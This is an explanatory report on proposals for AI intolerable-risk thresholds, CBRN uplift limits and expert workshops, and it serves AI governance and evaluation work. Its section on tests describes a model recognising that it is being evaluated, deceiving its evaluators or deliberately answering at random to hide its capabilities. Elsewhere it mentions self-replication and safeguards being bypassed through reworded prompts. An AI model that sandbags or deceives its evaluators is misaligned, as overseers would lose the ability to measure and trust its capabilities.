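In February 2025, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley went further than any of the expert surveys by proposing numerical limits. Their report, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), covers eight kinds of risk. Under its most detailed limit, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model would be an intolerable risk if access to it improved people's attack plans, or their chance of carrying out an attack, by at least 25 percentage points. The researchers also suggest a tentative limit of 60% on how often a model can tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Most of their other thresholds are qualitative.

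### From the working paper to the report

The team at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity held a roundtable on 12 November 2024 and published a working paper later that month. It then held an online workshop on 16 December and took comments by email.

The team says its working paper defined categories of dangerous capability that people could misuse, but left out harms that come from a model's limitations or everyday use. The February report added those harms, along with case studies and more advice on judging risk by means other than capability tests. The team had come to think that the most likely harms would build up gradually as AI spreads through critical areas, for example through large-scale discrimination. It attributes this change in view to recent policy developments, such as the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and says the same point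 came up in its workshops.

Participants came from academia, industry, civil society and government. The report lists 32 of them by name, but not their employers or which meeting they attended. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell; Risto Uuk, who led the 2024 survey on mitigations; and Richard Mallah, who co-wrote a risk assessment method that the report recommends. The exercise therefore also drew on the field's small circle of experts.

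Raman and colleagues say the December workshop "greatly influenced" the revision, but they published no votes or record of who argued for what, and they caution that participants do not necessarily endorse the recommendations. The thresholds are therefore the authors' own. On misinformation, the authors may have been less alarmed than the people they consulted. They report that a common theme in the literature and in feedback from AI experts was that the persuasive effects of frontier models are already unacceptable, but they consider the harm from AI-generated misinformation "arguably" not yet intolerable.

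### "Good, not perfect" thresholds

Raman and colleagues want companies and governments to prevent intolerable harm instead of responding to it afterwards. Because evidence about such harm is scarce, they ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

The Berkeley report proposes placing thresholds where a model "substantially" increases risk, before the increase becomes "severe", to leave a margin of safety. It does not treat every detectable increase as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason not to look for small ones. Under its proposal, a small increase should lead to more testing and better mitigations.

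Some of the Berkeley report's thresholds would apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them with cleverly worded prompts or remove them by training the model further. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which a risk is intolerable only if the company has not adequately mitigated it. A threshold that applies regardless of mitigations is close to what the OECD survey calls a red line.

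The report is less clear about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them, yet they also write that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management instead of an immediate halt. The margin of safety could explain this, since a model that has crossed an early threshold may still be some way from causing intolerable harm. For example, they write that self-replication can be a red line, but that the threshold should come several levels earlier. However, their list of thresholds includes self-replication itself, which leaves no margin.

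The Berkeley report proposes that governments decide how much harm is acceptable and that developers show their models stay below that level. To support outside control, it says that 51% to 78% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues agreed that third parties need to set thresholds. This misreads the survey, in which experts rated how well such thresholds would reduce risk, not who should set them.

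### The eight proposed thresholds

| Risk | When a model presents an intolerable risk | Form |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | It is substantially more useful than sources such as the internet and technical manuals for planning or carrying out an attack | Description, with numerical limits in a case study |
| Cyberattacks | It can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, change attackers' methods faster than defences can adapt, or expose targets that attackers previously left alone | Description |
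| Model autonomy | It can do open-ended work that contributes to critical steps in improving AI models, copy itself, help develop offensive autonomous weapons, or substantially accelerate sensitive research | Description; amount of acceleration left open |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud more effective than existing techniques do, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate, severe harm | Description; reach and engagement left open |
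| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators | Description, with a tentative 60% limit in a case study |
| Toxicity | It produces illegal toxic content on request, or its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations | Description |
| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and leads to substantially different outcomes between groups | Description, with a numerical guide in a footnote |
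| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace a substantial number of jobs, leaving large groups with no means to subsist because mitigations are inadequate | Description; number of jobs left open |

These thresholds are meant to cover only some of the ways each risk could become intolerable. For misinformation and autonomy, Raman and colleagues propose thresholds with blanks for others to fill in. One is a *y*% acceleration in AI development combined with a *z*% increase in the likelihood of losing control.

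### How the limit for weapons works

The case study on CBRN weapons gets from a harm to a number in five steps.

1. The harm is an attack with one of these weapons. The attackers could be novices who need help with a known weapon or experts trying to develop a new one.
2. The measure is uplift. Researchers have people plan an attack, some of them with the model's help, and specialists rate the plans on accuracy, completeness or the chance of success.
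3. The baseline is what people can do with the internet alone. For skilled attackers, researchers could also compare the model with textbooks and technical documents that are not online.
4. The limit is an increase of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, at any relevant stage of an attack. If researchers compare participants with experts instead, the limit is half the distance from novice to expert, provided that this is at least 10 points.
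5. The margin of safety is the distance between this limit and the "severe" level, at which the model lets non-experts perform like experts.

Raman and colleagues write the limit as "25%" but specify an absolute increase, so it means 25 percentage points. A rise in the chance of success from 40% to 65% would reach the limit, but a rise from 4% to 5% would not, even though it is a 25% relative increase.

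### An invented uplift study

Suppose researchers ask volunteers with little training to plan an attack. One group uses only the internet, and its plans average 40 out of 100 for accuracy. The other group also uses the model, and its plans average 62. The uplift is 22 points, just under the limit.

This result depends heavily on what the first group was allowed to use. With only the web pages that existed in 2023, the group might have scored 35. The model would then have an uplift of 27 points and exceed the limit. If the group could also use last year's AI models, it might have scored 52, and the uplift would shrink to 10 points. These are realistic choices, since Anthropic's October 2024 policy referred to the web as of about 2023.

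Raman and colleagues think comparisons with other AI models can be useful but warn against relying on them. If five successive models each improved scores by 10 points over the one before, every model would pass the comparison, even though the total increase would be 50 points. The authors worry most about models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them later.

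The number of volunteers matters too. Suppose that individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| People in each group | Measured uplift | 95% confidence interval | Average below 25? | Whole interval below 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 3 to 41 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 22 | 16 to 28 | Yes | No |
| 400 | 22 | 19 to 25 (24.8 before rounding) | Yes | Yes |

Raman and colleagues mention that developers could check either whether the average is below the limit or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. They don't choose between these rules, but they want more testing with a larger sample when the interval includes the limit. In this example, a company would need several hundred people per group to clear the model under the second, stricter rule.

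The more lenient rule gives companies a reason to run small studies. If the model's true uplift were 30 points, a study with 10 people per group would have about a 29% chance of measuring less than 25 points. With 100 people per group, the chance would be about 4%.

Small studies can also produce false alarms, because the limit applies to every stage of an attack. If the true uplift were 15 points at each of five stages, a study with 10 people per group would have about a 13% chance of measuring 25 points or more at a given stage. The chance of at least one such result across the five stages would be about 50% if the errors were independent. In practice it would be lower, since someone who does unusually well at one stage may also do well at the next.

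The expert comparison can lead to a different conclusion from the same data. If experts score 80, the halfway point between novices and experts is 60. The group with the model scored 62, so the model would be intolerable by this measure but tolerable under the 25-point limit. If experts score only 60, the 25-point limit falls at 65, which is above expert level and leaves no margin of safety.

### Why 25 points?

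The number comes from Anthropic, which used a 25-point increase in accuracy as a "yellow line" for CBRN weapons in its tests of Claude 3 Opus. Raman and colleagues treat this as roughly equal to their "substantial" level. They equate their "severe" level with Anthropic's "red line", where a non-expert performs as well as an expert. Anthropic had described the red line as a substantial lowering of barriers, and the Berkeley team takes this as a sign that Anthropic would tolerate more risk than the team would. The team calls its recommendations provisional.

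This explains why the team didn't choose the higher, expert-level limit, but not why the lower limit should be 25 points rather than 15 or 35. The team didn't derive that figure from an acceptable number of attacks or deaths. Borrowing it from a company is also awkward for researchers who object to companies setting thresholds alone. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), the same five researchers argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set thresholds as well as check them.

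Another problem is that the team applies Anthropic's figure, which was for accuracy, to the probability of success as well. A plan whose accuracy rises from 50% to 75% could still fail because of a single wrong step, whereas a 25-point increase in the probability of success means 25 more successful attacks for every 100 attempts.

For an attack with mass casualties, even a smaller increase could be disastrous. In the invented example at the start of this report, ten groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Suppose the attack has four independent stages, and a group has a 10% chance of completing each. A model that raised this chance to 34% at every stage would stay under the limit, because each increase would be 24 points. But it would raise each group's overall chance of success from 0.01% to about 1.3%, and the yearly chance of at least one successful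 attack from about 0.1% to about 13%. The regulator in that example would allow only 0.2%.

Raman and colleagues prefer uplift because estimates of the likelihood of an attack are unreliable. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. That is a 23-fold range, and critics contested the assumptions behind it. Raman and colleagues eventually want their thresholds to include an explicit risk tolerance and likelihood estimates. They also want evaluators to examine how capabilities combine, which might catch the model in the four-stage example. Until then, their limit is easier to apply than a risk threshold, but the amount of risk it allows is unknown.

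### Does a better plan mean a more successful attack?

Someone with an excellent written plan may still be unable to obtain the materials or do the laboratory work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Epoch AI attributes this largely to how little the tests can reveal, and thinks uplift studies involving physical work are probably necessary to learn more. It still considers the danger plausible and believes Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards in 2025.

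Raman and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might seem tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. But they don't think anyone can estimate that chance reliably, so they set the threshold as if the other barriers might fail.

The report's reasoning is strongest if the tests tend to exaggerate danger, because delaying a useful model is less harmful than missing a danger that could kill many people. But tests can also understate danger. A volunteer who spends a day on a fictional plan may get less out of a model than a determined attacker who uses it for months. A low limit helps compensate for this, but nobody knows how low it would have to be.

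Tests would also become less informative if a model could recognise them and hide what it can do. Raman and colleagues therefore call a model that can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators an intolerable risk, whatever the subject of the test. They have high confidence in that threshold, but methods for detecting deception directly are immature, so they propose instead measuring how often a model can tell a test from real use. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and they consider a model that reaches 60% to be at risk of deceiving its evaluators. They say the developer should then stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence of alignment, meaning that the model pursues the goals its developer intended.

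The length of the test matters here too. A model that only guesses has about a 10% chance of getting at least 30 of 50 questions right, but a negligible chance of getting at least 300 of 500 right. A model could also recognise a test and still behave honestly. The report's greater concern is that a model that recognises tests might deliberately answer at random and score 50%. The report expresses less confidence in the 60% limit and advises regulators to rely mainly on the description.

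### Do discrimination and toxicity belong on the same list?

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes frontier AI frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, where conventional risk management may not be enough. Companies can handle other risks through their broader policies. On this view, a biased hiring tool is a serious problem but does not require the same procedure as a biological weapon.

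Raman and colleagues reply that a narrow focus on misuse and catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already causes and lets industry avoid responsibility for it. Many small harms can also add up to a severe one, for example if lenders across a country use the same biased model. Newman and colleagues doubt that cross-industry initiatives are independent, since leading developers provide nearly all of their funding. That funding is a reason for caution about the Forum's position, but it doesn't show which risks need intolerable-risk thresholds.

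Discrimination is on the list as a severe harm but needs a different method, because it depends on how a bank or hospital uses the model, which the developer may not know before release. The Berkeley team therefore recommends regular audits that compare outcomes between groups. It gives a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as a typical sign of little disparity, provided that auditors also check combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together.

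For example, if a bank using an AI model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio is 0.75, which is outside the range. If the bank's human staff had produced a ratio of 0.65, the model would be an improvement under a measure based on uplift, but the audit would still find a disparity. Raman and colleagues would not excuse the model for improving on the staff's ratio, because they reject existing harm as a justification for similar harm from AI. However, their main threshold for discrimination refers to "acceptable industry standards", which would give the industry considerable influence over the limit. They oppose such influence elsewhere.

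The toxicity threshold is too strict if read literally. A model crosses it by complying with requests for illegal toxic content, and the report gives no minimum rate. According to the report, users can bypass virtually all safeguards, so almost any capable model could cross this threshold. A regulator would have to decide how often a model may fail, how much effort a user must make and how serious the content must be. For some illegal content, such as sexual images of children, the regulator might allow no failures in ordinary use and still need a separate standard for determined attacks.

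The Berkeley report proposes different responses to different risks. In its case study on misinformation, it recommends separate limits for different uses. An error about house plants matters less than an error about medicine, so a model whose answers are too uncertain for a hospital might still be acceptable elsewhere. The report would bar such a model from sensitive uses without necessarily stopping its development. Separate limits for each use suit the risk of discrimination much better than a single limit on the model, but they move much of the work from the developer to regulators in each sector.

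### Would recent models cross the limits?

Three months after the report came out, Claude Opus 4 may have met its description of the CBRN threshold. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model provided enough uplift to require its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. Newman and colleagues quote Anthropic as finding "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". The Berkeley threshold also refers to a substantial increase, and its numerical version applies to any relevant stage of an attack.

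But similar wording doesn't establish that the uplift reached 25 points, and being unable to rule out a danger is different from measuring it. Under the Berkeley team's stricter rule, a study that can't rule out a 25-point uplift would call for more testing. Anthropic instead relied on its own threshold and safeguards. In June 2025, Newman and colleagues wrote that models were approaching established thresholds, but did not say that any had crossed the thresholds they had proposed.

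*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that allows a closer comparison. It tested a model at Amazon before release, using criteria fixed in advance and participants with limited scientific training. For chemical scenarios, for instance, participants needed at least one university-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have completed a degree in the field. Some planned an attack with only the internet, some used the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

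They confirmed "material" uplift, meaning an improvement that is statistically significant and large enough to matter, only for radiological weapons. An improvement can meet that definition without reaching 25 points. On their 11-point accuracy scale, the Berkeley limit would be a gain of 2.5 steps. The radiological result therefore raises concern but doesn't by itself establish a breach of that limit. For the other three types of weapon, the lack of confirmed uplift is reassuring but weaker than evidence that the uplift was below 25 points.

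Gupta and colleagues found that the model's instructions were sometimes rated equivalent to an expert's, for more than one type of weapon. For most types, however, they did not confirm that the model improved people's plans. The limit in the Berkeley proposals concerns how much better people perform with the model, so ratings of the model's own answers do not measure it directly.

Neither result would necessarily apply to more skilled attackers. Raman and colleagues expect baselines to differ widely between novices and experts. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. These programmes already have trained staff, so a study of students could miss the help that matters to them, such as solving one difficult technical problem.

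Evidence on cyberattacks is harder to match to the Berkeley thresholds. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning level for helping with high-impact cyberattacks. According to Newman and colleagues, Google thought a revised model might reach the full threshold within months. Google's threshold concerned large reductions in the cost of an attack, while the Berkeley thresholds concern new or highly sophisticated attacks, attackers outpacing defenders, and newly vulnerable targets. Cheaper attacks could expose smaller organisations that weren't previously worth attacking, but a test score alone can't show that this has happened.

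For autonomy, whether a model crosses the Berkeley threshold for accelerating AI research depends on what "substantially accelerates" means. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rediscovered four of five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task and that AI raised productivity about fourfold. If these figures are accurate, they could put the model over the threshold. But the summary also reports that Anthropic attributed recent faster progress to human research and did not expect a fourfold productivity gain to make progress four times as fast. The threshold doesn't specify whether to measure researchers' productivity or the pace of progress, so Anthropic could consider the model below it while an outside evaluator considers it above.

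## What did other workshops on thresholds conclude?

At three other meetings, experts discussed how to limit the risks of AI but did not agree on a number for any limit. A group convened by researchers in Oxford worked on sorting AI systems into risk tiers but did not settle the boundaries between them. In Paris, experts disagreed over whether numerical limits from older industries could apply to AI. At the Athens Roundtable, held in London, participants listed things that AI should never do, but many of these prohibitions had no test for whether a system had violated them.

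### Oxford: tiers of risk

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the groundwork for a "gold standard" for risk tiers. A risk tier is one of several ordered levels of risk, each with its own precautions. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo with 15 authors, reports on the discussion but doesn't include the number of participants, their identities or the date they met.

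They offer four tiers as an illustration: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. A system's tier depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. In their example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% chances of those harms, respectively, might both be unacceptable.

These percentages illustrate the method and are not recommended limits. For insignificant harms, the "risky" and "dangerous" tiers would have to fit between 85% and 95%. The example also doesn't specify a time period or what counts as serious.

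The definition of "serious" matters a lot if tiers depend on expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. If the insignificant harm has a severity of 1, its expected harm is 0.85 when acceptable and 0.95 when unacceptable, so the limit lies between those values. For the same limit to allow a 1% chance of the serious harm but not a 5% chance, the serious harm must be between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. A catastrophe could be a million times as bad as the insignificant harm, and the limit would then allow a probability of only about one in a million.

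### What each tier would require

Caputo and colleagues don't list the precautions for each tier, but they describe two ways of choosing them.

One is a risk budget, under which the company estimates a system's risk and chooses whichever mitigations reduce it to an acceptable level. Outside auditors could check the result. This approach rewards companies for finding cheaper or more effective mitigations, but it requires good estimates of how much each one helps. In an invented example, suppose the limit is a 1% chance of some harm, a model's risk is 3%, and the company has two safeguards that each halve the risk. Together they would reduce it to 0.75% if they worked independently. If the same cleverly worded prompt defeated both, the second safeguard would add little and the risk would stay near 1.5%, above the limit.

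A regulator could instead require particular mitigations in each tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might be better while the science of mitigation is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against safety. For example, they suggest that protecting a model's weights from theft might be worth requiring regardless of cost. They consider the choice between the two approaches partly political and don't recommend either one.

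Under either approach, a company should not deploy a system if mitigations can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level. Caputo and colleagues add that attackers can currently remove or get around mitigations, so extremely capable systems may be unacceptable whatever safeguards they have. The Berkeley team used similar reasoning for some of its thresholds.

Companies would classify a system repeatedly, beginning with a forecast before training and continuing after release. A model could therefore move to a higher tier without changing if, for instance, somebody discovers a new way around its safeguards or a skilled malicious group emerges. The developer would then have to add mitigations to bring it back down, which is much harder for a model whose weights anyone can download.

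### Numbers first, then scenarios, then capabilities

Caputo and colleagues want tiers based on numerical estimates where risks can be modelled. They consider cyberattacks a good candidate because security specialists already have methods for managing the risk, a baseline to compare it with and systems for reporting incidents. They also expect AI to cause minor harm before major harm, because it will be able to exploit weak systems before well-defended ones. That would give regulators some warning, although perhaps not much if a new model were far more capable than the last. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores such a threshold using Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of each event depends on other events.

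Other harms are harder to quantify. Losing control of an AI system could lead to such varied outcomes that analysts struggle to estimate their severity, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all. For these harms, Caputo and colleagues would describe harmful scenarios, assigning the highest tier to a scenario that happened in full and lower tiers to partial versions. If scenarios didn't work either, they would base the tiers only on capabilities.

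This order differs from the advice of Koessler and colleagues, who would base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. The two documents are closer than this difference suggests. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both, and the Oxford memo describes a standard to work towards, with capability tests expected to remain the baseline for measuring risk.

They also want a safety buffer below each boundary, so that measurement errors don't put a system in too low a tier. If the boundary is a 1% risk and estimates may be half the true value, a company could treat any estimate above 0.5% as over the boundary. The buffers would be larger where measurement is worse and in the higher tiers.

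### What the Oxford group left open

Caputo and colleagues think the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept, but don't settle how. They mention surveys of affected people and "revealed preferences" as places to start. The OECD's experts were neutral on average about using revealed preferences.

Participants also debated whether tiers should take account of benefits, including the harm of keeping a safe system off the market. The memo favours including benefits in principle, but proposes that the standard focus on harm until there are better ways to weigh the two. At present, nobody can predict how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer, or say how much economic growth would make up for deaths in a terrorist attack.

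How to add up the risks from different companies is also unsettled. Caputo and colleagues point out that society is exposed to all of these risks at once. If ten companies each ran an independent 1% risk of the same kind of disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 9.6%, so a limit that seems strict for one company may be too loose for an industry.

The only conclusion they describe as a consensus of the group is that the current mix of corporate, governmental and third-party oversight is "likely suboptimal". People who want strict regulation and people who want less government involvement could both agree with that.

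### Paris: can AI borrow limits from older industries?

The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held their session on 7 February 2025, shortly before the main Paris summit. The OECD's two-hour programme listed introductions, a presentation of the OECD survey and two panels with nine speakers in total. The panels included speakers from the EU AI Office, the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI Security Institute. The programme set aside no time for drafting or voting, so the event was closer to a panel debate than to a workshop that produces joint recommendations.

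The OECD's summary of the session also mentions representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The listed speakers from those fields were a division head at the OECD's own Nuclear Energy Agency and a university professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering. Neither represented a company that runs reactors or builds aircraft, so the panels may have covered how safety limits work in principle more than what companies must do to meet them.

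Both industries define acceptable risk with precise probabilities, such as aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants thought this would be difficult for frontier AI because it is new, with few past incidents to learn from, and because it is general-purpose, which makes it hard to estimate all the risks it could pose.

Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a good argument against waiting for decades of accident records, because engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of individual parts. If a cooling pump fails one time in 100 and an independent backup also fails one time in 100, both will fail about one time in 10,000.

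The reply doesn't address the objection that AI is general-purpose. A reactor has one main purpose, and its designers can list many of the ways it might release radiation. People use the same AI model to write software, answer medical questions and perhaps plan attacks. Attackers also change their methods when a safeguard stops them, while equipment failures don't adapt in this way. The history of nuclear power is therefore a reason to start work on limits early, but it doesn't provide a numerical limit for AI or show that anyone could measure compliance with one.

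### From risk to capability, and which risks count

Several participants in Paris raised the problem of translating a limit on risk into a limit on capability. The risk models that connect the two are so uncertain that organisations have set thresholds in different ways. Participants valued human studies as one way of tracking risks. But a capability threshold depends on both how much a model helps and how many people will try to misuse it, and a human study measures only the first.

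Participants noticed more agreement on which risks to cover. AI developers often set thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. But Anterola, Ball and colleagues write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that companies' capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them or verify whether a model has crossed one.

Some participants also warned against groupthink about which risks matter. People may prioritise different risks because of their expertise, influence or values, and participants wanted the familiar categories reassessed against a broad range of possible harms. They cautioned against applying the same standard to every risk, since cybercrime is an established problem with plenty of evidence, while autonomy risks are newer.

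Participants acknowledged that every threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and the OECD's summary adds that quantification bias can conceal this judgement. A limit of one in a million, for example, may look like a scientific finding, but somebody had to decide that one in 100,000 was too dangerous. The session left basic questions open, including how to stop companies gaming a threshold and what should happen when a system crosses one.

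### Athens: from naming risks to prohibitions

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, organised the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law with the OECD and UNESCO on 4 December 2025. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports 140 attendees, with panels in the morning and two closed sessions in the afternoon.

The session on unacceptable risks had 76 participants from 16 countries, some of them from governments, AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. They worked in facilitated groups under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* draws on anonymised transcripts, which staff analysed using a platform called deliberAIde.

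Participants had to name risks that should never be permitted and consider how to define and enforce red lines against them. The organiser had helped launch a campaign for AI red lines less than three months earlier. The session was therefore well suited to developing red lines, but it was a poor test of whether experts prefer them to other approaches.

The groups covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, much like the company thresholds discussed in Paris. They also covered manipulation and children's safety, control of critical infrastructure, military uses, and human rights and justice. This fits the warning about groupthink, since a different set of people produced a longer list of risks. The list may also be longer because participants in Athens were asked about uses of AI as well as the capabilities of frontier models.

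Participants went beyond naming risks, as these examples show:

| Area | A red line that participants discussed | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | No answers containing information that can help malicious actors develop these weapons | How much help is too much, since ordinary chemistry can also help |
| Persuasion | No public release of a system that can shift beliefs or create attachments on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users | The proportion of users and the size of the effect |
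| Loss of control | No systems that update their own weights autonomously in real time | Other routes to self-improvement |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without human intervention | How carefully a person must check a recommendation |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI system that can launch them autonomously | How countries could verify one another's compliance |
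| Courts | No AI system that decides criminal penalties | How far a judge may rely on an AI system's advice |

Several of these prohibit a use of AI, not a capability, so the term "red line" is broader here than in the OECD survey.

### Did Athens produce measurable limits?

It produced some clear rules but no numerical ones. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), the behaviour that a red line prohibits should ideally be "well-defined and measurable". A ban on systems that update their own weights in real time comes close without needing a number, because engineers can inspect whether a system does this.

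The red lines on persuasion and weapons don't meet that standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in companies' policies, which it says identify the right concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda, warns that without measurable definitions, a company can reinterpret a rule to allow its next, more powerful model. The Berkeley limit of 25 percentage points has other problems, but an evaluator could show that a model had exceeded it.

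Participants came closest to proposing a measurement when they suggested uplift studies for manipulation, in which researchers would compare people with and without an AI system's help and also test what the system achieves on its own. The report doesn't specify what difference would be unacceptable. It recommends thresholds at which developers would slow down or stop as capabilities increase, but describes them as "yet to be defined".

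Participants noted that AI already helps to improve AI and that the process is continuous, so any cutoff would look arbitrary and be open to dispute. Arbitrary cutoffs such as speed limits can still be useful, but a company that has to stop just above one will ask why the cutoff isn't slightly higher.

Several participants also thought that industry's demand for quantifiable evidence could mean that psychological harm never gets addressed, because such harm is hard to measure. It varies between people and often appears late. On children's use of AI, some participants wanted strict bans, while others feared that broad restrictions would violate children's rights to free expression or leave them unprepared for a world with AI.

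Participants broadly agreed that governments should introduce red lines gradually, through procurement rules, sector-specific regulations and existing laws, instead of waiting for an ambitious treaty. They saw later summits as promising places to define thresholds. The *Statement on RSI 2026*, from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments in September 2026 to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities.

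### Numbers, descriptions and who decides

| | Oxford convening | Paris session | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Preferred where risks can be modelled; cutoffs left open | Participants disagreed about adopting limits like those of older industries | None proposed |
| Descriptions | Scenarios where numbers don't work, then capabilities | Companies' capability thresholds, which are easier to test | Prohibitions on capabilities, behaviours and uses |
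| Who decides | The public and governments decide how much risk to accept | Governments, developers, civil society, academia and the public stay involved | In one proposal, governments set acceptable risk and licensed outsiders verify compliance |

The Oxford and Athens approaches could be combined. A flat prohibition suits an autonomous nuclear launch because few people would want to weigh its benefits against a small risk. A general-purpose model that might help some criminals while improving many companies' security requires a judgement of degree, which risk tiers allow.

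Neither the Oxford memo nor the Athens proposal for licensed certifiers would give companies the final say on acceptable risk. Under the Athens proposal, a company that failed an inspection could lose its licence to operate. But another Athens recommendation would have regulators mainly check whether companies keep to their own published limits. That would be quicker, since many companies already have safety frameworks, but companies would still choose the limits. A company with loose limits could pass every inspection while a stricter competitor with a safer model failed.

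### How much does consensus in an invited workshop mean?

Invitations affect a workshop's conclusions. People who think thresholds are pointless are less likely to be invited to a meeting about setting them, and less likely to accept. Suppose 30% of AI experts opposed red lines, but only 5% of those who accepted an invitation did. A meeting of 76 people would then include about four opponents instead of 23, and its organisers could truthfully report broad agreement.

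Several people also took part in more than one of these exercises. Jonas Schuett, Bosco Hung and Robert Trager co-wrote both the Oxford memo and the OECD survey by Schuett and colleagues. Trager moderated both panels in Paris, where Karine Perset, who also co-wrote the survey, presented its results before the discussion. Malcolm Murray spoke on one of the panels and later co-wrote the Oxford memo. Similar conclusions from these exercises therefore don't independently confirm one another.

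Unattributed discussion lets company employees and government officials criticise their own organisations, but readers can't tell who supported what. The "several participants" in Athens who opposed waiting for quantifiable evidence might all have worked for campaign groups, or they might have included company employees, which would be more surprising and informative. The Paris summary also attributes its points to "participants", although the programme names the panellists.

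Small groups make the problem worse. The Future Society cautions that the specific red lines "gathered notable support" in group discussions but don't represent full consensus, and it gives no counts. An idea that seven of the ten people at one table liked might qualify as having notable support even if the other 66 participants never discussed it. The Future Society ends the same report by claiming that the areas discussed reflect "growing global consensus". People from 16 countries can't establish that, particularly when participants described US–China rivalry as a serious obstacle to common rules.

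Some claims of agreement are more credible because other evidence supports them. The Future Society reports strong consensus in Athens on requiring independent evaluations before deployment. Outside verification was also the most popular idea in the OECD survey, whose respondents rated each statement individually. The Future Society also reports strong consensus on cryptographic commitments, which are tamper-proof records that would stop developers from secretly changing their claims about a system. The OECD survey has no comparable evidence of support for this more technical proposal.

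Workshops can make more progress with a narrower subject and more time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a two-day workshop on AI systems that do AI research, at which 20 participants reached general agreement on two thresholds and four policy recommendations. The workshop's organisers chose the participants too, but a group that spends two days on one risk has more opportunity to find out whether it really agrees than one that covers seven areas in an afternoon.

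Organisers could make claims of consensus easier to check by holding an anonymous vote on each proposed limit, publishing the results by sector, and reporting how many people declined the invitation. If the Athens participants had voted on whether a model that persuades 5% of its users to change a political belief should stay off the market, readers would know more about where they would set the limit than they can learn from a statement that "a large proportion" is too many.

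## Have Delphi studies been used to set AI thresholds?

No Delphi study appears to have been used to set AI thresholds. A brief search of research databases and the web on 4 December 2026 found no published Delphi study in which frontier AI experts stated how much risk they would accept. Researchers have used the method to estimate how likely AI is to cause harm, and to find out which risks and rules experts consider most important. The likelihood estimates can help turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, but only after someone has chosen the risk threshold.

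### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe rounds of private estimates and anonymous feedback. A typical study has five steps:

1. The organisers define the question and decide when the study will stop.
2. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an answer with written reasons.
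3. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers, including the reasons for unusually high or low ones.
4. The experts revise their answers or keep them.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they meet the stopping rule.

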